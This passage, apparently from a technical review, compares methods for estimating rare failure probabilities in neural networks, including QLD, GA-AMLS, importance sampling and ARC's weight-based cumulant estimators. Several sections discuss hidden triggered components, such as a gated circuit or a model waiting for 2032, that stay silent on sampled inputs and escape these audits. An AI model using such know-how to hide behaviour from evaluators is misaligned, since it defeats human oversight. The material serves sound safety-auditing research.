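An invented example shows how large the error can be. Suppose both parts are close to zero on most inputs, but on one input in 1,000 both become large at once, each with a random sign. Positive and negative products cancel, so the correlation is zero. The network outputs t when both parts are large and positive, which happens on one input in 4,000. Each part is large and positive on one input in 2,000, so QLD's estimate tends towards (1/2,000)², or one in 4 million, which is 1,000 times too low.

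Now suppose the two parts are never large on the same input, and each is large on one input in 1,000. The correlation is again zero and QLD gives the same estimate, but the true probability is zero. More samples would not correct either error, because the estimate would converge to the wrong value.

Parulekar and Liu found that QLD usually overestimated the probabilities of rare tokens, especially the rarest. The network may also be unable to produce some of the recombined vectors, because its last rescaling step constrains every real activation vector, and a mixture of two vectors may not satisfy that constraint.

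### Splitting a rare event into common steps

Parulekar and Liu replace recombination with a random search through activation space, which they call Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting, or GA-AMLS. Like the search for extreme answers by Eshra and colleagues, GA-AMLS uses multilevel splitting, which breaks a rare event into fairly common steps. It moves through activations instead of prompts, so the steps can be small and continuous. Let s be a score that reaches zero when the event happens, and choose levels L₁ < L₂ < … < L_K = 0. With L₀ below every possible score,

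Pr[ s ≥ 0 ] = Pr[ s ≥ L₁ | s ≥ L₀ ] · Pr[ s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁ ] · … · Pr[ s ≥ L_K | s ≥ L_(K−1) ].

If there are ten levels and a quarter of the points that reach one level also reach the next, the probability is (1/4)¹⁰, or about one in a million. A few thousand points are enough to estimate each factor of 1/4.

1. Run the network on 65,536 inputs, record the activations just before the final rescaling step, and whiten them.
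2. Choose a distribution to represent all activations, including those beyond the sample. This is called the prior. GA-AMLS gives every whitened coordinate a Student-t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom, a bell-shaped curve with heavier tails than the normal.
3. Start with 2,000 points, called particles, drawn from the recorded activations. The score of a particle is the target's logit minus the highest other logit.
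4. Set the next level so that about 40% of the particles are above it. Discard the rest, and copy survivors at random until there are 2,000 again.
5. Move every particle through 900 small random steps, so that the copies spread out. Reject any step that takes a particle below the current level.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until the level reaches zero, then multiply the fractions that survived.

At 40% per level, an event with a probability of one in a million takes about 15 levels.

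The random steps have to keep the particles distributed according to the prior, restricted to scores above the current level. Each proposed step has the form

u′ = u + h · ∇ log π(u) + √(2h) · ξ,

where π is the prior, h sets the step size and ξ is random noise. The middle term pulls the particle towards activations that the prior considers more likely. An acceptance rule like the one in the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm then corrects for bias in the proposals. The gradient comes from the prior and not from the network, so nothing in a single step aims at the target token. Progress towards it comes from discarding low-scoring particles at every level.

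Ideal multilevel splitting is unbiased only for the event's probability under the prior, so the estimate depends heavily on the tails the researcher chose. A coordinate exceeds 5 about once in 490 draws under the Student-t prior, but would do so about once in 3.5 million draws under a standard normal prior.

Parulekar and Liu tested the effect of this choice on 12 target tokens, using random strings of hexadecimal characters as inputs. With a normal prior, GA-AMLS gave an estimate at least 1,000 times too low for 11 of the 12 tokens. The same happened for six tokens with 10 degrees of freedom, one with 5, and none with 3, which gave the heaviest tail tested. The choice made little difference for the other two input distributions they checked. An evaluator who doesn't already know the true probabilities can't be sure which kind of distribution they are working with.

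GA-AMLS also assumes independence between all 512 whitened coordinates, because its prior is a product of separate curves, one for each coordinate. QLD assumes only that a and b are independent and preserves any dependence within b. For Parulekar and Liu, the advantage of GA-AMLS is that its assumption is explicit and easy to replace. When they tried a prior in which extreme values tend to occur together, the one bad underestimate on hexadecimal strings disappeared. This result covers only one token, but it suggests that the missing dependence can matter.

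Like QLD, the method may count activations that no real text could produce. The paper describes the estimates as diagnostic evidence, not certified bounds.

### A silent component leaves no trace

Suppose an evaluator uses one of these methods to estimate how often the network with the gated component answers "John" when it should answer "Mary". A sample of 65,536 inputs has a 94% chance of containing no trigger, in which case the component adds nothing to any of the recorded activations.

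A second network that lacks the component but is otherwise identical to this one produces exactly the same activations on a sample without a trigger. The mean, covariance and whitened vectors are therefore the same, and so is the unembedding. Gaussian Logit Difference, QLD and GA-AMLS calculate their estimates from this information and some random numbers, so they give the same estimate for both networks. If ordinary variation produces the wrong name on one input in a billion, a perfect extrapolation returns one in a billion for both networks, which is 1,000 times too low for the network with the component.

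A heavier-tailed prior does not solve this. The particles in GA-AMLS may well pass through activations like those the component would cause, but the estimate measures how often ordinary variation would produce them. The component produces them through a separate mechanism, at a rate unrelated to the spread of the other activations. A very heavy tail could happen to raise the estimate to one in a million, but it would raise it just as much for the network without the component.

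Wu gives a minimal example of the same problem. A unit receives a standard normal number x and outputs x − 10 if that is positive, and 0 otherwise. It is active with probability below 10⁻²³, so no feasible sample of its outputs can distinguish it from a unit that always outputs zero. The difference is clear from the unit's formula, which is a reason to calculate activation distributions from the weights.

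If the sample happens to include the trigger, QLD gains little from it. If the trigger's a is large enough to produce "John" with any b, 65,536 of the 4.3 billion pairs succeed, and the estimate is one in 65,536, about 15 times too high. Ordinary sampling would give the same figure, because the trigger's effect is not split between a and b.

Methods for finding features inside a network can also miss those that matter only on rare inputs. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to describe activations as sums of a few features from a long list. The Alignment Research Center warns that if the autoencoder's training sample contains no catastrophic inputs, it may never learn the features that matter for predicting them. Even if the training objective covers rare inputs, the autoencoder may still miss these features if the objective is an average over inputs. The Center gives the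 example of a "lethality" feature, which could help predict catastrophe but be almost useless for describing typical activations.

### Rare failures made of common parts

Activation extrapolation may work when each part of a rare condition appears often in the sample but the combination does not. The Alignment Research Center imagines a detector that flags an action as catastrophic if it is too large in 20 directions at once. If a separate feature drives each direction and is active on one input in 100, then treating the features as independent gives a probability of (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰, that all 20 are active at once. This probability is too small to confirm by sampling, but each feature would be active many times in a few thousand inputs.

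Hilton has a similar hope for the model that waits for 2032. That model might have three neurons, each of which detects a different detail, such as the president's name, and misbehave only if all three are active. An estimator that examined the model's internals could identify the combination as dangerous without determining what text would activate any of the neurons.

The gated component can be such a case if the evaluator records the right quantity. The version that responds to "red" followed by "kite" acts only if h, the number of correct words minus 1.5, is positive. In a sample of 65,536 inputs, about 66 begin with "red" and about 66 have "kite" in second place, but probably none have both. If the evaluator records the two contributions to h separately and recombines them as QLD does, about 66 · 66 of the 65,536² pairs of contributions make h positive. This gives the correct probability,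 one in a million, with a typical error of about 17%.

Fitting a normal distribution to h itself would give an estimate that is far too low. The mean of h is about −1.5 and its standard deviation is about 0.045, so a positive value would be more than 33 standard deviations above the mean, with a probability below 10⁻²⁴⁵. The same sample can give a good or a very bad estimate depending on how the evaluator models it.

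The good estimate also requires the two words to occur independently. In real text, they occur together more often than by chance because "red kite" is the name of a bird. In the Center's example, the error could be far greater. Suppose one input in 10,000 is about a weapon, and on those inputs each of the 20 features is independently active with a probability of 0.9. All 20 would then be active on about 12% of those inputs, or roughly one input in 80,000 overall, rather than one in 10⁴⁰.

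An evaluator who records only the final activations misses the contributions to h, because the gate sets them to zero unless both words are present. When an audience member asked how QLD looks inside the model, Hilton agreed that it uses only the last layer and said that better methods should make much more use of earlier layers. Such a method also has to calculate how the earlier activations affect the output.

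### Estimating how often an explanation disagrees

QLD could in principle estimate how often an explanation fails. The extension below is derived from the geometry of the method, and no one has tested it.

The evaluator runs the network and the circuit on the same n inputs and joins their final activation vectors for each input. For networks like those of Wu and Hilton, the joined vector has 1,024 numbers instead of 512. Whitening, splitting and recombining work as before. The evaluator then estimates the probability that the network outputs t and the circuit does not.

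The joined vectors for which the network outputs t form a convex region, and so do those for which the circuit outputs t. The event is the part of the first region that lies outside the second. A difference of two convex regions need not be convex, but counting is still easy. For each b, let I be the interval of values of a for which the network outputs t, and J the interval for which the circuit does. Their overlap is also an interval, so

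number of disagreeing pairs for this b = (values of a in I) − (values of a in both I and J).

If the interval I runs from 2 to 6 and J from 3 to 8, they overlap from 3 to 6, and the disagreeing values lie between 2 and 3. Adding the counts over all b and dividing by n² gives the estimated probability.

Choosing d takes one more step, because the method needs the shortest vector in a region that may not be convex. The circuit fails to output t when at least one rival has a higher logit than t. For each rival, the vectors for which the network outputs t but the circuit gives that rival a higher logit than t form a convex region. The evaluator can find the shortest vector in each of these regions and use the shortest of all. GA-AMLS wouldn't need this step, since it only requires a score, which could be the KL divergence between the two outputs minus the tolerance τ. This score reaches zero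 when the explanation is wrong by τ.

Both versions estimate disagreement from the differences observed between the network and the circuit. A very accurate explanation leaves few differences to use, and whitening magnifies the small ones that remain, including noise. In the extreme case, the circuit matches the network exactly except for the gated component, which is inactive throughout the sample, so the two halves of every joined vector are identical. The covariance matrix then has no inverse, and the evaluator must whiten only the directions that vary. The halves remain identical after any recombination, so QLD estimates the probability of disagreement as exactly zero.

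## Choosing an estimator: how they are scored and how they rank

The two preceding sections described five ways to estimate a rare probability. ITGIS and MHIS use importance sampling, searching for triggering inputs and reweighting them, while Gaussian Logit Difference, QLD and GA-AMLS extrapolate from activations. Wu and Hilton compared all of these except GA-AMLS, which did not yet exist, and importance sampling did best. In 2026 Parulekar and Liu tested GA-AMLS against QLD, ITGIS and MHIS on the same networks and input distributions, and importance sampling did worst. The results disagree mostly because the two papers scored the estimators differently.

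### The shared benchmark

The benchmark's task is to estimate how often a network gives its highest logit to a target token. The benchmark uses three small transformers, with one, two and four layers, and eight input distributions whose tokens are independent of each other. For each network and distribution, the researchers picked up to 256 targets at random from the tokens whose true probability of getting the highest logit is between one in a billion and one in 100,000.

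Wu and Hilton found the true probabilities by running each network on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs and counting how often the event occurred. The estimators were limited to roughly 2¹⁶ (65,536) runs. With so few samples, ordinary sampling would almost always give an estimate of zero.

The "true" probabilities are also estimates. A one-in-a-billion token turns up about four times in 2³² inputs, so its measured probability has a relative standard error of 48%. For a token ten times as common, the error is 15%. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) object to benchmarks that rely on so few hits in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*. The objection is fair for the rarest individual tokens, but the estimators' errors are usually much larger than this sampling error.

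### Two loss functions

Ordinary squared error is useless here. An estimate of zero for a one-in-a-billion event has a squared error of 10⁻¹⁸, which looks excellent. Wu and Hilton used the Itakura–Saito loss, which depends only on the ratio of the true probability P to the estimate P̂:

loss = P/P̂ − ln(P/P̂) − 1.

It is zero for a perfect estimate. An estimate ten times too low costs 10 − 2.3 − 1, or about 6.7, while one ten times too high costs 0.1 + 2.3 − 1, or about 1.4. The asymmetry grows with the error, and even an estimate 1,000 times too high costs only 5.9. (A footnote in the Alignment Research Center's summary has P and P̂ the other way round, which would reverse the asymmetry.)

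The Itakura–Saito loss is also a proper scoring rule, meaning that someone who is unsure of P does best by reporting its expected value. If P is equally likely to be one in a million or one in a billion, the best report is about one in 2 million. If the score were the squared error of the logarithm, the best report would be one in 32 million, which understates the risk.

An estimate of exactly zero, which importance sampling often returns, has an infinite loss. Wu and Hilton therefore transformed every estimate x into

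a · xᶜ + b

before scoring it. For each target, they chose a, b and c to minimise the loss on the other targets for the same method, network and distribution. A positive b replaces every zero with a small positive number. But the fit needs the true probabilities of up to 255 other tokens, and an evaluator who had those would hardly need an estimator.

Parulekar and Liu removed the fit and changed the loss. Their Shifted-Power Bregman loss is

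loss = P^(α−2) · ∫ (t − P) / (t + ε)^α dt, with t running from P to P̂.

The integral adds up a penalty for every probability between the true value and the estimate. The penalty is higher near zero, so a larger α penalizes underestimates more. The factor in front makes the penalty for a tenfold error nearly the same for common and rare events. An optional setting, γ, gives the rarest events extra weight.

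With α = 2 and ε = 0, this is the Itakura–Saito loss. With α = 1.5, a tenfold error in either direction receives the same penalty, about 3.0. For an audit of catastrophic risks, Parulekar and Liu suggest an α between 3 and 6. At α = 4, the penalty for a tenfold underestimate is 1,750 times the penalty for a tenfold overestimate.

The small shift ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero. With the shifts Parulekar and Liu chose, an estimate of zero for a one-in-a-million event has a loss of about 1,065 at α = 1.5 and about 3 million at α = 2. These values are somewhat arbitrary because they fall steeply as ε grows. The comparison between QLD and GA-AMLS depends much less on ε. The score still uses the true probabilities, as any benchmark must, but they no longer alter the estimates.

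### The rankings

With the fitted correction, both importance sampling methods beat QLD, and QLD beat Gaussian Logit Difference, which barely beat the best constant guess. The Alignment Research Center treats that guess's score as the score of ordinary sampling, because ordinary sampling nearly always returns zero and its zeros would be replaced by a constant. ITGIS did better on the smaller networks and MHIS on the larger ones. Results varied widely between input distributions, and Hilton suspects that some distributions are much harder than others.

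Without the correction, Parulekar and Liu obtained these average losses over the eight distributions, where lower is better and only numbers in the same row are comparable:

| Relative cost of errors | Layers | MHIS | ITGIS | QLD | GA-AMLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal (α = 1.5) | 1 | 456 | 225 | 67 | 17 |
| Equal (α = 1.5) | 2 | 453 | 443 | 54 | 51 |
| Equal (α = 1.5) | 4 | 380 | 707 | 47 | 28 |
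| Underestimates cost more (α = 2) | 1 | 312,000 | 83,800 | 7.9 | 670 |
| Underestimates cost more (α = 2) | 2 | 285,000 | 338,000 | 2,017 | 20,500 |
| Underestimates cost more (α = 2) | 4 | 279,000 | 538,000 | 857 | 4,547 |

The huge losses for importance sampling come largely from estimates of zero, which both methods often returned for the rarest tokens. ITGIS does better than MHIS on the one-layer network and worse on the four-layer one, a finding from 2024 that still holds.

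QLD rarely has this problem, but its overestimates get worse as tokens become rarer. In the one-layer network at α = 1.5, its average loss was 14 for tokens seen at least 2,000 times in the reference run, the same as if every estimate were about 80 times too high. For tokens seen 5 to 19 times, the average loss was 139, the same as if every estimate were about 5,000 times too high.

GA-AMLS has less bias than QLD but more scatter, and some of its estimates are far too low. It beat QLD in 20 of the 24 combinations of network and distribution at α = 1.5, but lost in all 24 at α = 2. A few of these low estimates are enough to cause the reversal. If one estimate in 256 is 100,000 times too low, it adds about 390 to the average loss at α = 2 but only 2.5 at α = 1.5.

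Random hexadecimal strings contribute over 90% of GA-AMLS's average loss on the two-layer network at α = 2. They also explain its near tie with QLD on that network at α = 1.5. On the other seven distributions, the average loss is 19 for GA-AMLS and 52 for QLD.

GA-AMLS's lead also depends on how rare the events are. For tokens with a probability below about one in 2 million, it had a lower loss than QLD at α = 1.5 in all three networks. For more common tokens, QLD did better in the two larger networks. When Parulekar and Liu dropped the tokens with the least reliable reference counts, GA-AMLS no longer beat QLD consistently at equal costs, though it still did when they gave rarer events extra weight.

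None of these losses is good in absolute terms. Guessing one in 10 million for every token would give an average loss of about 4.6 at α = 1.5, lower than any method in the table. That guess is never wrong by more than a factor of 100, because the benchmark contains only tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. An evaluator facing a new event wouldn't know the range in advance, so this isn't a practical way to estimate its probability. But the comparison shows that the size of a raw estimate can't be trusted much, although ITGIS, MHIS and QLD all beat the best constant guess after Wu and Hilton's fit rescaled them.

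### Why the two papers disagree

The fit helps importance sampling far more than it helps QLD. Suppose a search finds no trigger for a token whose true probability is one in 100 million. If the fit replaces the zero with one in 50 million, the corrected estimate is twice the true value and its Itakura–Saito loss is 0.2. The uncorrected zero has a loss of about 30,000 at α = 2. The replacement works well because the searches in this benchmark mostly fail on the rarest tokens, so a very low probability is a good guess when a search finds nothing. The fit can also shrink QLD's overestimates, but the Itakura–Saito loss already penalises these lightly.

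The two rankings therefore measure different things. Wu and Hilton's corrected scores measure how much information the estimates contain for someone who can calibrate them against known answers. The 2026 scores measure how accurate the estimates are without that calibration, which is closer to the situation of someone auditing a new network. A smaller part of the change in ranking comes from Parulekar and Liu fixing an error in the QLD code that had made the method look worse.

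The later comparison doesn't hold compute equal, either. GA-AMLS takes 300 to 400 times as long per target as QLD and 3 to 7 times as long as the importance sampling methods. Judging by the reported operation counts, one GA-AMLS estimate takes about as much arithmetic as 8 million ordinary runs of the network. In that many runs, a one-in-a-million event would occur about eight times. Counting those occurrences requires no assumption about the shape of the tail, and the same runs could be reused for every target. So the case for GA-AMLS is strongest for events rarer than about one in 10 million.

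The comparison also included few methods. The Alignment Research Center acknowledges that more advanced samplers might have beaten ITGIS and MHIS, and that it didn't try them because it was more interested in activation extrapolation.

### Matching the method to the audit

If missing a failure is much worse than raising a false alarm, QLD is the better of the two activation methods, because it tends to overestimate. It also takes little enough compute to run on thousands of possible outputs. But it can still underestimate badly. On hexadecimal strings, its average loss for the two-layer network was about 14,600 at α = 2. No overestimate could produce a loss above about 20, so at least one estimate must have been more than 14,000 times too low.

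QLD is a poor choice if avoiding false alarms is important. Suppose a developer will delay a release if a failure's rate exceeds one in a million, and the true rate is one in 100 million. An estimate 1,000 times too high would put the rate at one in 100,000 and delay the release unnecessarily. GA-AMLS is more likely to be close to the true rate for an event this rare, but its estimates vary enough to put any single one in doubt.

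Importance sampling is still useful in both kinds of audit because it can produce an actual input on which the failure occurs, proving that the failure is possible. No activation method can do this. Parulekar and Liu recommend checking their own estimates against real inputs. A sensible order is to screen many outputs with QLD, run GA-AMLS on those that look worrying, and then search for inputs that produce them. If the search fails, the failure may still be possible, since searches often failed in the benchmark even though every target could occur.

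### Signs of an untrustworthy estimate

A zero from importance sampling is the easiest warning to recognise. It means that the search found nothing, and an evaluator should report it that way instead of as a probability. If the search does find hits, the evaluator can check whether a few of them dominate the estimate. Yang and colleagues monitor the stability of their weights with the effective sample size, which is

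(Σ w)² / Σ w²,

where w is the weight of each sample. For 100 hits of equal weight it is 100, but if one hit has nearly all the weight it is close to 1, and the estimate then depends on a single draw.

A large effective sample size can still be misleading. Suppose an event can occur in two ways, and the second accounts for 99% of its probability. If the search distribution finds only the first, the evaluator may see 100 hits of equal weight and get an estimate 100 times too low. Yang and colleagues call this under-coverage. The evaluator can't detect it from the sample, because the search never drew the inputs with heavy weights.

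Repeating an estimate is not a reliable check on its accuracy, because the results can be almost the same five times and still be wrong by a factor of 1,000. Parulekar and Liu ran GA-AMLS and QLD five times on each of 264 targets. Within a typical setting, repeated GA-AMLS estimates of the same target varied by a factor of about 1.3 or less, and QLD estimates varied even less. Across targets, the standard deviation of the errors was between 0.7 and 3.1 orders of magnitude for GA-AMLS and between 0.6 and 1.8 for QLD.

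The opposite can happen with importance sampling. An estimator that returned zero in 999 runs out of 1,000, and 1,000 times the right answer in the other, would be unbiased. There is a 90% chance that 100 runs would all return zero. The measured squared error, relative to the truth, would then be 1, although the real value is about 1,000. Yang and colleagues instead report how many orders of magnitude separate the estimate from the truth in 95% of repeated runs. This estimator would score badly on that measure because it almost always returns zero. Their own importance sampling method was off by 1.2 orders of magnitude on average for events below one in 10 million on GPT-2, using 128 samples per estimate after training. Those events were random outputs for a fixed prompt, so the figure isn't comparable with the benchmark results above.

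QLD's estimate can settle on a wrong value as the sample grows, because more data reduces its random error but not the error from treating dependent parts as independent.

The best way to check an estimator is to try it on similar events that are common enough to count directly. Parulekar and Liu tuned GA-AMLS on tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in 1,000. An evaluator could use such events to look for estimates that are zero, vary widely, or level off far from the true value. Passing this test is only weak evidence that an estimator will work on rarer events, because bias can grow as events become rarer, as QLD's does.

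### What the benchmark leaves out

Every event in the benchmark is the choice of one token, but a harmful plan or a piece of sabotaged code spans many tokens. The inputs are strings of independent tokens, so they lack the structure of real prompts. The networks have at most four layers and 512 activations per position, so the ranking may not hold for current language models. Eshra and colleagues estimated probabilities for whole responses from much larger models, but their estimates changed substantially with the prompt distribution. Nobody has compared ITGIS, MHIS, QLD and GA-AMLS in that setting.

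All the targets also have a true probability of at least about one in a billion, so the benchmark can't measure how often a method would raise an alarm about an event that never happens.

The benchmark lacks a network with a planted mechanism that acts at a known, very low rate, which is its most important omission for judging explanations. The target tokens are rare, but nobody knows whether a dedicated component produces any of them or whether they are extremes of ordinary variation. QLD and GA-AMLS could therefore do well on the benchmark and still miss a gated component, without any zero or scattered estimates to warn the evaluator.

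## Calculating activation distributions from the weights

Importance sampling, QLD and GA-AMLS all begin by running the network on sampled inputs, so they can miss a component that is inactive on all those inputs, even though its weights are available. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is developing estimators that start from a formally specified input distribution and use the weights to calculate, layer by layer, roughly how the activations are distributed.

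If a component acts only when a standard normal variable z exceeds 4.75, an evaluator who reads that threshold from the weights can calculate the probability that it acts, about one in a million, without sampling any inputs. Deep inside a network, however, z combines many earlier activations, and the calculated probability is only as accurate as the description of z's distribution.

### Describing a distribution with cumulants

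If a set of numbers has a joint normal distribution, their means and covariances determine it completely. Describing other distributions takes more detail, which cumulants provide. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order cumulants are the variances and covariances. Cumulants of third and higher order are all zero for a normal distribution, so they measure how far a distribution departs from normal.

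The formal definition works through averages of products. For three quantities A, B and C it is

E[ABC] = κ(A)κ(B)κ(C) + κ(A)κ(B,C) + κ(B)κ(A,C) + κ(C)κ(A,B) + κ(A,B,C),

with one term for each way of dividing the three into groups. Here κ(A) is the mean of A and κ(A,B) is the covariance of A and B. The last term, κ(A,B,C), is whatever the means and covariances leave unexplained. The same rule defines cumulants of any order.

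One step is easy to work out by hand. A ReLU, a common activation function, outputs z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. If z is standard normal, the mean of the output is

∫ z · e^(−z²/2) / √(2π) dz, from 0 to infinity, = 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399.

The average of the squared output is 1/2, because the ReLU zeroes negative inputs, which contribute half of the average of z². The variance is therefore 0.5 − 0.399², or 0.341. The third cumulant is about 0.327, which is positive because the distribution has a long right tail.

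Suppose a neuron in the next layer subtracts one such output from another, independent one. The difference has a mean of 0, a variance of 0.682 and a third cumulant of 0. If it were normal, passing it through a second ReLU would give a mean of √0.682 · 0.399, or 0.329. The exact mean is 0.282, so the normal approximation is 17% too high. The difference is exactly zero a quarter of the time, which never happens with a normal variable. A correction based on the fourth cumulant lowers the estimate to 0.313. A sum of hundreds of activations with random weights is much closer to normal than this difference of two, so the approach suits wide networks best.

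### Passing cumulants through a network

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* applies this idea to MLPs that alternate between multiplying by a weight matrix and applying an activation function. Every layer has n numbers. The inputs are independent standard normal variables, and the weights are independent normal variables with variance 2/n. The task is to estimate the average output of one particular network, given its weights. The algorithm tracks cumulants up to a chosen order K.

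1. Start with the cumulants of the inputs. Each variance is 1 and everything else is 0.
2. At each matrix multiplication, update the cumulants. If the activations have means μ and covariance matrix Σ, multiplying by W gives means Wμ and covariances WΣWᵀ. Higher orders follow the same pattern, with one copy of W for each quantity in the cumulant.
3. At each activation function, replace the function with a series of polynomials, the Hermite expansion, whose first few terms fit it as closely as possible for a normally distributed input. Use the series to calculate the output's cumulants from the input's, leaving out terms that should be small.
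4. At the end, report the means.

Matrix multiplication adds no error, so the approximation comes from step 3. For K = 2 and a ReLU, that step multiplies the covariance of two neurons by each neuron's probability of being positive. If two standard normal variables have a covariance of 0.1, the estimated covariance of their outputs is 0.1 · ½ · ½ = 0.025, and the exact value is 0.0258. The omitted terms involve higher powers of the covariance, which are tiny in a wide random network because two different neurons typically have a covariance of about 1/√n.

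The shortcut fails for a neuron's covariance with itself, which stays near 1 however wide the network is. Using the shortcut there would give the ReLU output a variance of ¼ instead of 0.341. The algorithm therefore handles cases where a neuron is repeated separately, and for odd K it also tracks one summary number from the next order up. When the researchers removed both adjustments, the error stopped shrinking with width. With both in place, the mean squared error falls in proportion to 1/nᴷ, so for K = 3, doubling the width of a wide network cuts the error to an eighth.

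### The theorem and the main experiment

Sampling needs about 1/ε² runs to reach a mean squared error of ε². Each run takes on the order of n² operations, so the total is on the order of n²/ε². The fastest version of the algorithm provably reaches the same error in time of order n/ε², a factor of n less, by storing the higher-order cumulants in compressed form.

The theorem assumes that the depth stays fixed while the width grows and that the activation functions are polynomials. It doesn't cover the main experiments because they use ReLUs, which are not polynomials, though the researchers believe they could extend the proof. The target ε² must be at most of order 1/n², a precision for which sampling would need at least about n² runs, but it can't shrink faster than every fixed power of 1/n. The guarantee is for the error averaged over random choices of weights, so the error on a particular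 network could still be large.

Those experiments compared the algorithm with sampling on ReLU networks up to 256 wide, with 2 to 12 hidden layers. The average over 2³⁴ runs, about 17 billion, served as the true answer. For the same amount of arithmetic at width 256, the fastest versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight, these versions did worse than sampling once K reached 4. The advantage was generally smaller when measured by running time, because the code performs some simple operations inefficiently.

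### Rare events in random networks

To test the algorithm on rare events, the researchers replaced the last ReLU with a threshold that outputs 1 if its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output is the probability of crossing the threshold. They used 205 random networks of width 256 with four hidden layers, including the threshold layer, and grouped them by their true probabilities. The algorithm tracked cumulants up to third order and used about as much arithmetic as 5,695 ordinary runs of a network.

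That many runs can't measure probabilities much below one in 5,695. The algorithm's relative error stayed under 30% for probabilities 100 times smaller, or about one in 570,000. It beat every baseline until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times smaller, about one in 57 million. One baseline always answers zero, which has a relative error of 100%, so beating the baselines near the end of that range doesn't require much accuracy. Sampling does far worse there than always answering zero. At one in a million, the typical relative error from 5,695 runs would be about 1,300%, because a single hit makes the estimate 176 times too high.

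Another baseline estimated the mean and variance of the threshold's input from samples and assumed a normal tail, much like Gaussian Logit Difference. Calculating the mean and variance from the weights instead made little difference, so most of the error came from ignoring the higher cumulants. A baseline that also estimated the third cumulant from samples was more accurate, but still less accurate than the calculation from the weights.

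A small third cumulant can greatly change tail probabilities. Suppose z has mean 0, variance 1 and a third cumulant of 0.1, which would be hard to see in a histogram. The first correction to the normal tail raises the estimated chance that z exceeds 4.75 from 1.0 to 2.8 in a million. With a third cumulant of −0.1, the same formula gives −0.8 in a million, which is impossible for a probability. A few cumulants may therefore not be enough to estimate probabilities this far into the tail.

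The algorithm can also compare two networks. The researchers stacked a "teacher" and a smaller "student" into one network that receives the same input twice, then calculated the average squared difference between their outputs A and B from

E[(A − B)²] = (E[A] − E[B])² + Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 · Cov(A, B).

They trained the student by reducing this estimate, which was slightly less efficient than ordinary training on samples. A circuit could in principle replace the student, and applying a threshold to A − B would give the probability that the explanation is wrong instead of the average difference. The method's main weakness would remain, since its guarantees are for random weights.

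### Seeing the parts of a trigger

A calculation from a trained network's weights might reveal a trigger by analyzing the neurons that detect its parts. For example, suppose Hilton's model that waits for 2032 misbehaves only when three neurons, which each check one detail, are all active. If those details are random in the input distribution, the estimator calculates how often each neuron is active and how their activity is related. The later weights then show what would happen if all three were active at once, even if nobody has a document that activates them all.

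Let A, B and C equal 1 when the corresponding neuron is active and 0 otherwise. The probability that all three are active is E[ABC], which the cumulant formula splits into five terms. If each neuron is active on 1% of inputs and they are independent, only the first term remains, and the probability is 0.01³, or one in a million. But a document with one detail right may be more likely to have the others right too. If each pair has a covariance of 0.001, the three middle terms add 0.00001 each, and the probability rises to 31 in a million even if the last term is zero. QLD doesn't make this correction because it treats its two parts as independent.

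Hilton hopes that once developers can see the branch that leads to the bad behaviour, they could remove it or select a model that lacks it. An estimator might work even for an input distribution that nobody can sample, such as all inputs whose hash begins with a long row of zeros.

### The matching sampling principle

The example assumes that the three neurons are easy to find. ARC's more general hope is a conjecture called the matching sampling principle: whatever random sampling can estimate, a calculation from the weights can estimate at least as well, if it receives suitable information about the structure of those weights. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) states it roughly as follows. For every network architecture there is an estimator, and for every setting of the weights there is a piece of advice no longer than a constant times the weights themselves, such that for every tolerance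 ε

- the estimator takes no more time than about 1/ε² runs of the network,
- its squared error is at most ε² times the variance of the network's output, which is what sampling achieves in that time, and
- it is "mechanistic".

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Informally, a mechanistic estimator never assumes that cases it hasn't examined resemble those it has. Suppose a network maps n bits to 0 or 1, and a rough calculation puts its average output near 0. If the estimator then checks 100 inputs and gets 1 every time, it should count only those 100 and return 100/2ⁿ. Sampling would give 1. To justify an estimate of 1, a mechanistic estimator would need advice that explains why the output is always 1.

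The first version of the principle had a loophole, because the advice could state the answer. ARC closed it by requiring the same advice to work for a randomly chosen question about the network, so the advice can't list every answer in advance.

The argument for the principle is that a pattern too strong to be chance must have a cause, which the advice can describe. Suppose a circuit with 100 input bits outputs 1 on 49% of inputs, where a rough calculation predicts 50%. About 10,000 samples would reveal the gap. If the gap arises because several parts of the circuit reuse the same bits, the advice can describe the resulting correlations. If only ten bits matter and the 49% is a coincidence of how the output depends on them, the advice can list those bits, and the estimator can check all 1,024 combinations.

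This intuition is unproven, and its consequences are bold. The paper on random MLPs points out that, if it is correct, one could estimate how often one chess program beats another without having them play. So far, the evidence comes mostly from random problems. In addition to the work on MLPs, ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* covers problems such as estimating the chance that a random point satisfies many random linear conditions at once. For 20 conditions in a high-dimensional space, this chance is about one in a million.

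### Trained networks

Training creates structure that the random-network calculation leaves out. Even for a network with one hidden layer and a trained output layer, ARC doesn't expect tracking low-order cumulants to work, because the important cumulants may be of high order. Suppose two neurons independently take the values 1 and −1 with equal probability, and a third equals their product. Every mean and every covariance between two neurons is zero, just as if all three were independent, and only the third-order cumulant shows the connection. A similar pattern across 20 neurons would appear only at order 20, far beyond what the algorithm can track. ARC is trying to supply the necessary information as advice collected during training, but in November 2025 it had only a partial solution.

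ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026) shows how quickly the difficulty grows. It collects tiny networks trained on simple tasks, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. The smallest network for this task has 10 parameters and takes a list of two numbers, x₀ and x₁. Its decision depends on the sign of a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where the positive coefficients a₀ and a₁ take different values in six regions of the plane. In four regions, the coefficients guarantee the right answer. In the other two, they are equal to within about one part in 2,048, so the network errs only in a thin wedge beside the line x₀ = x₁. The wedge covers about one in 13,000 of the possible directions, which is very close to the measured error rate. The researchers found this fairly rare failure and its frequency with a handful of operations, whereas sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs.

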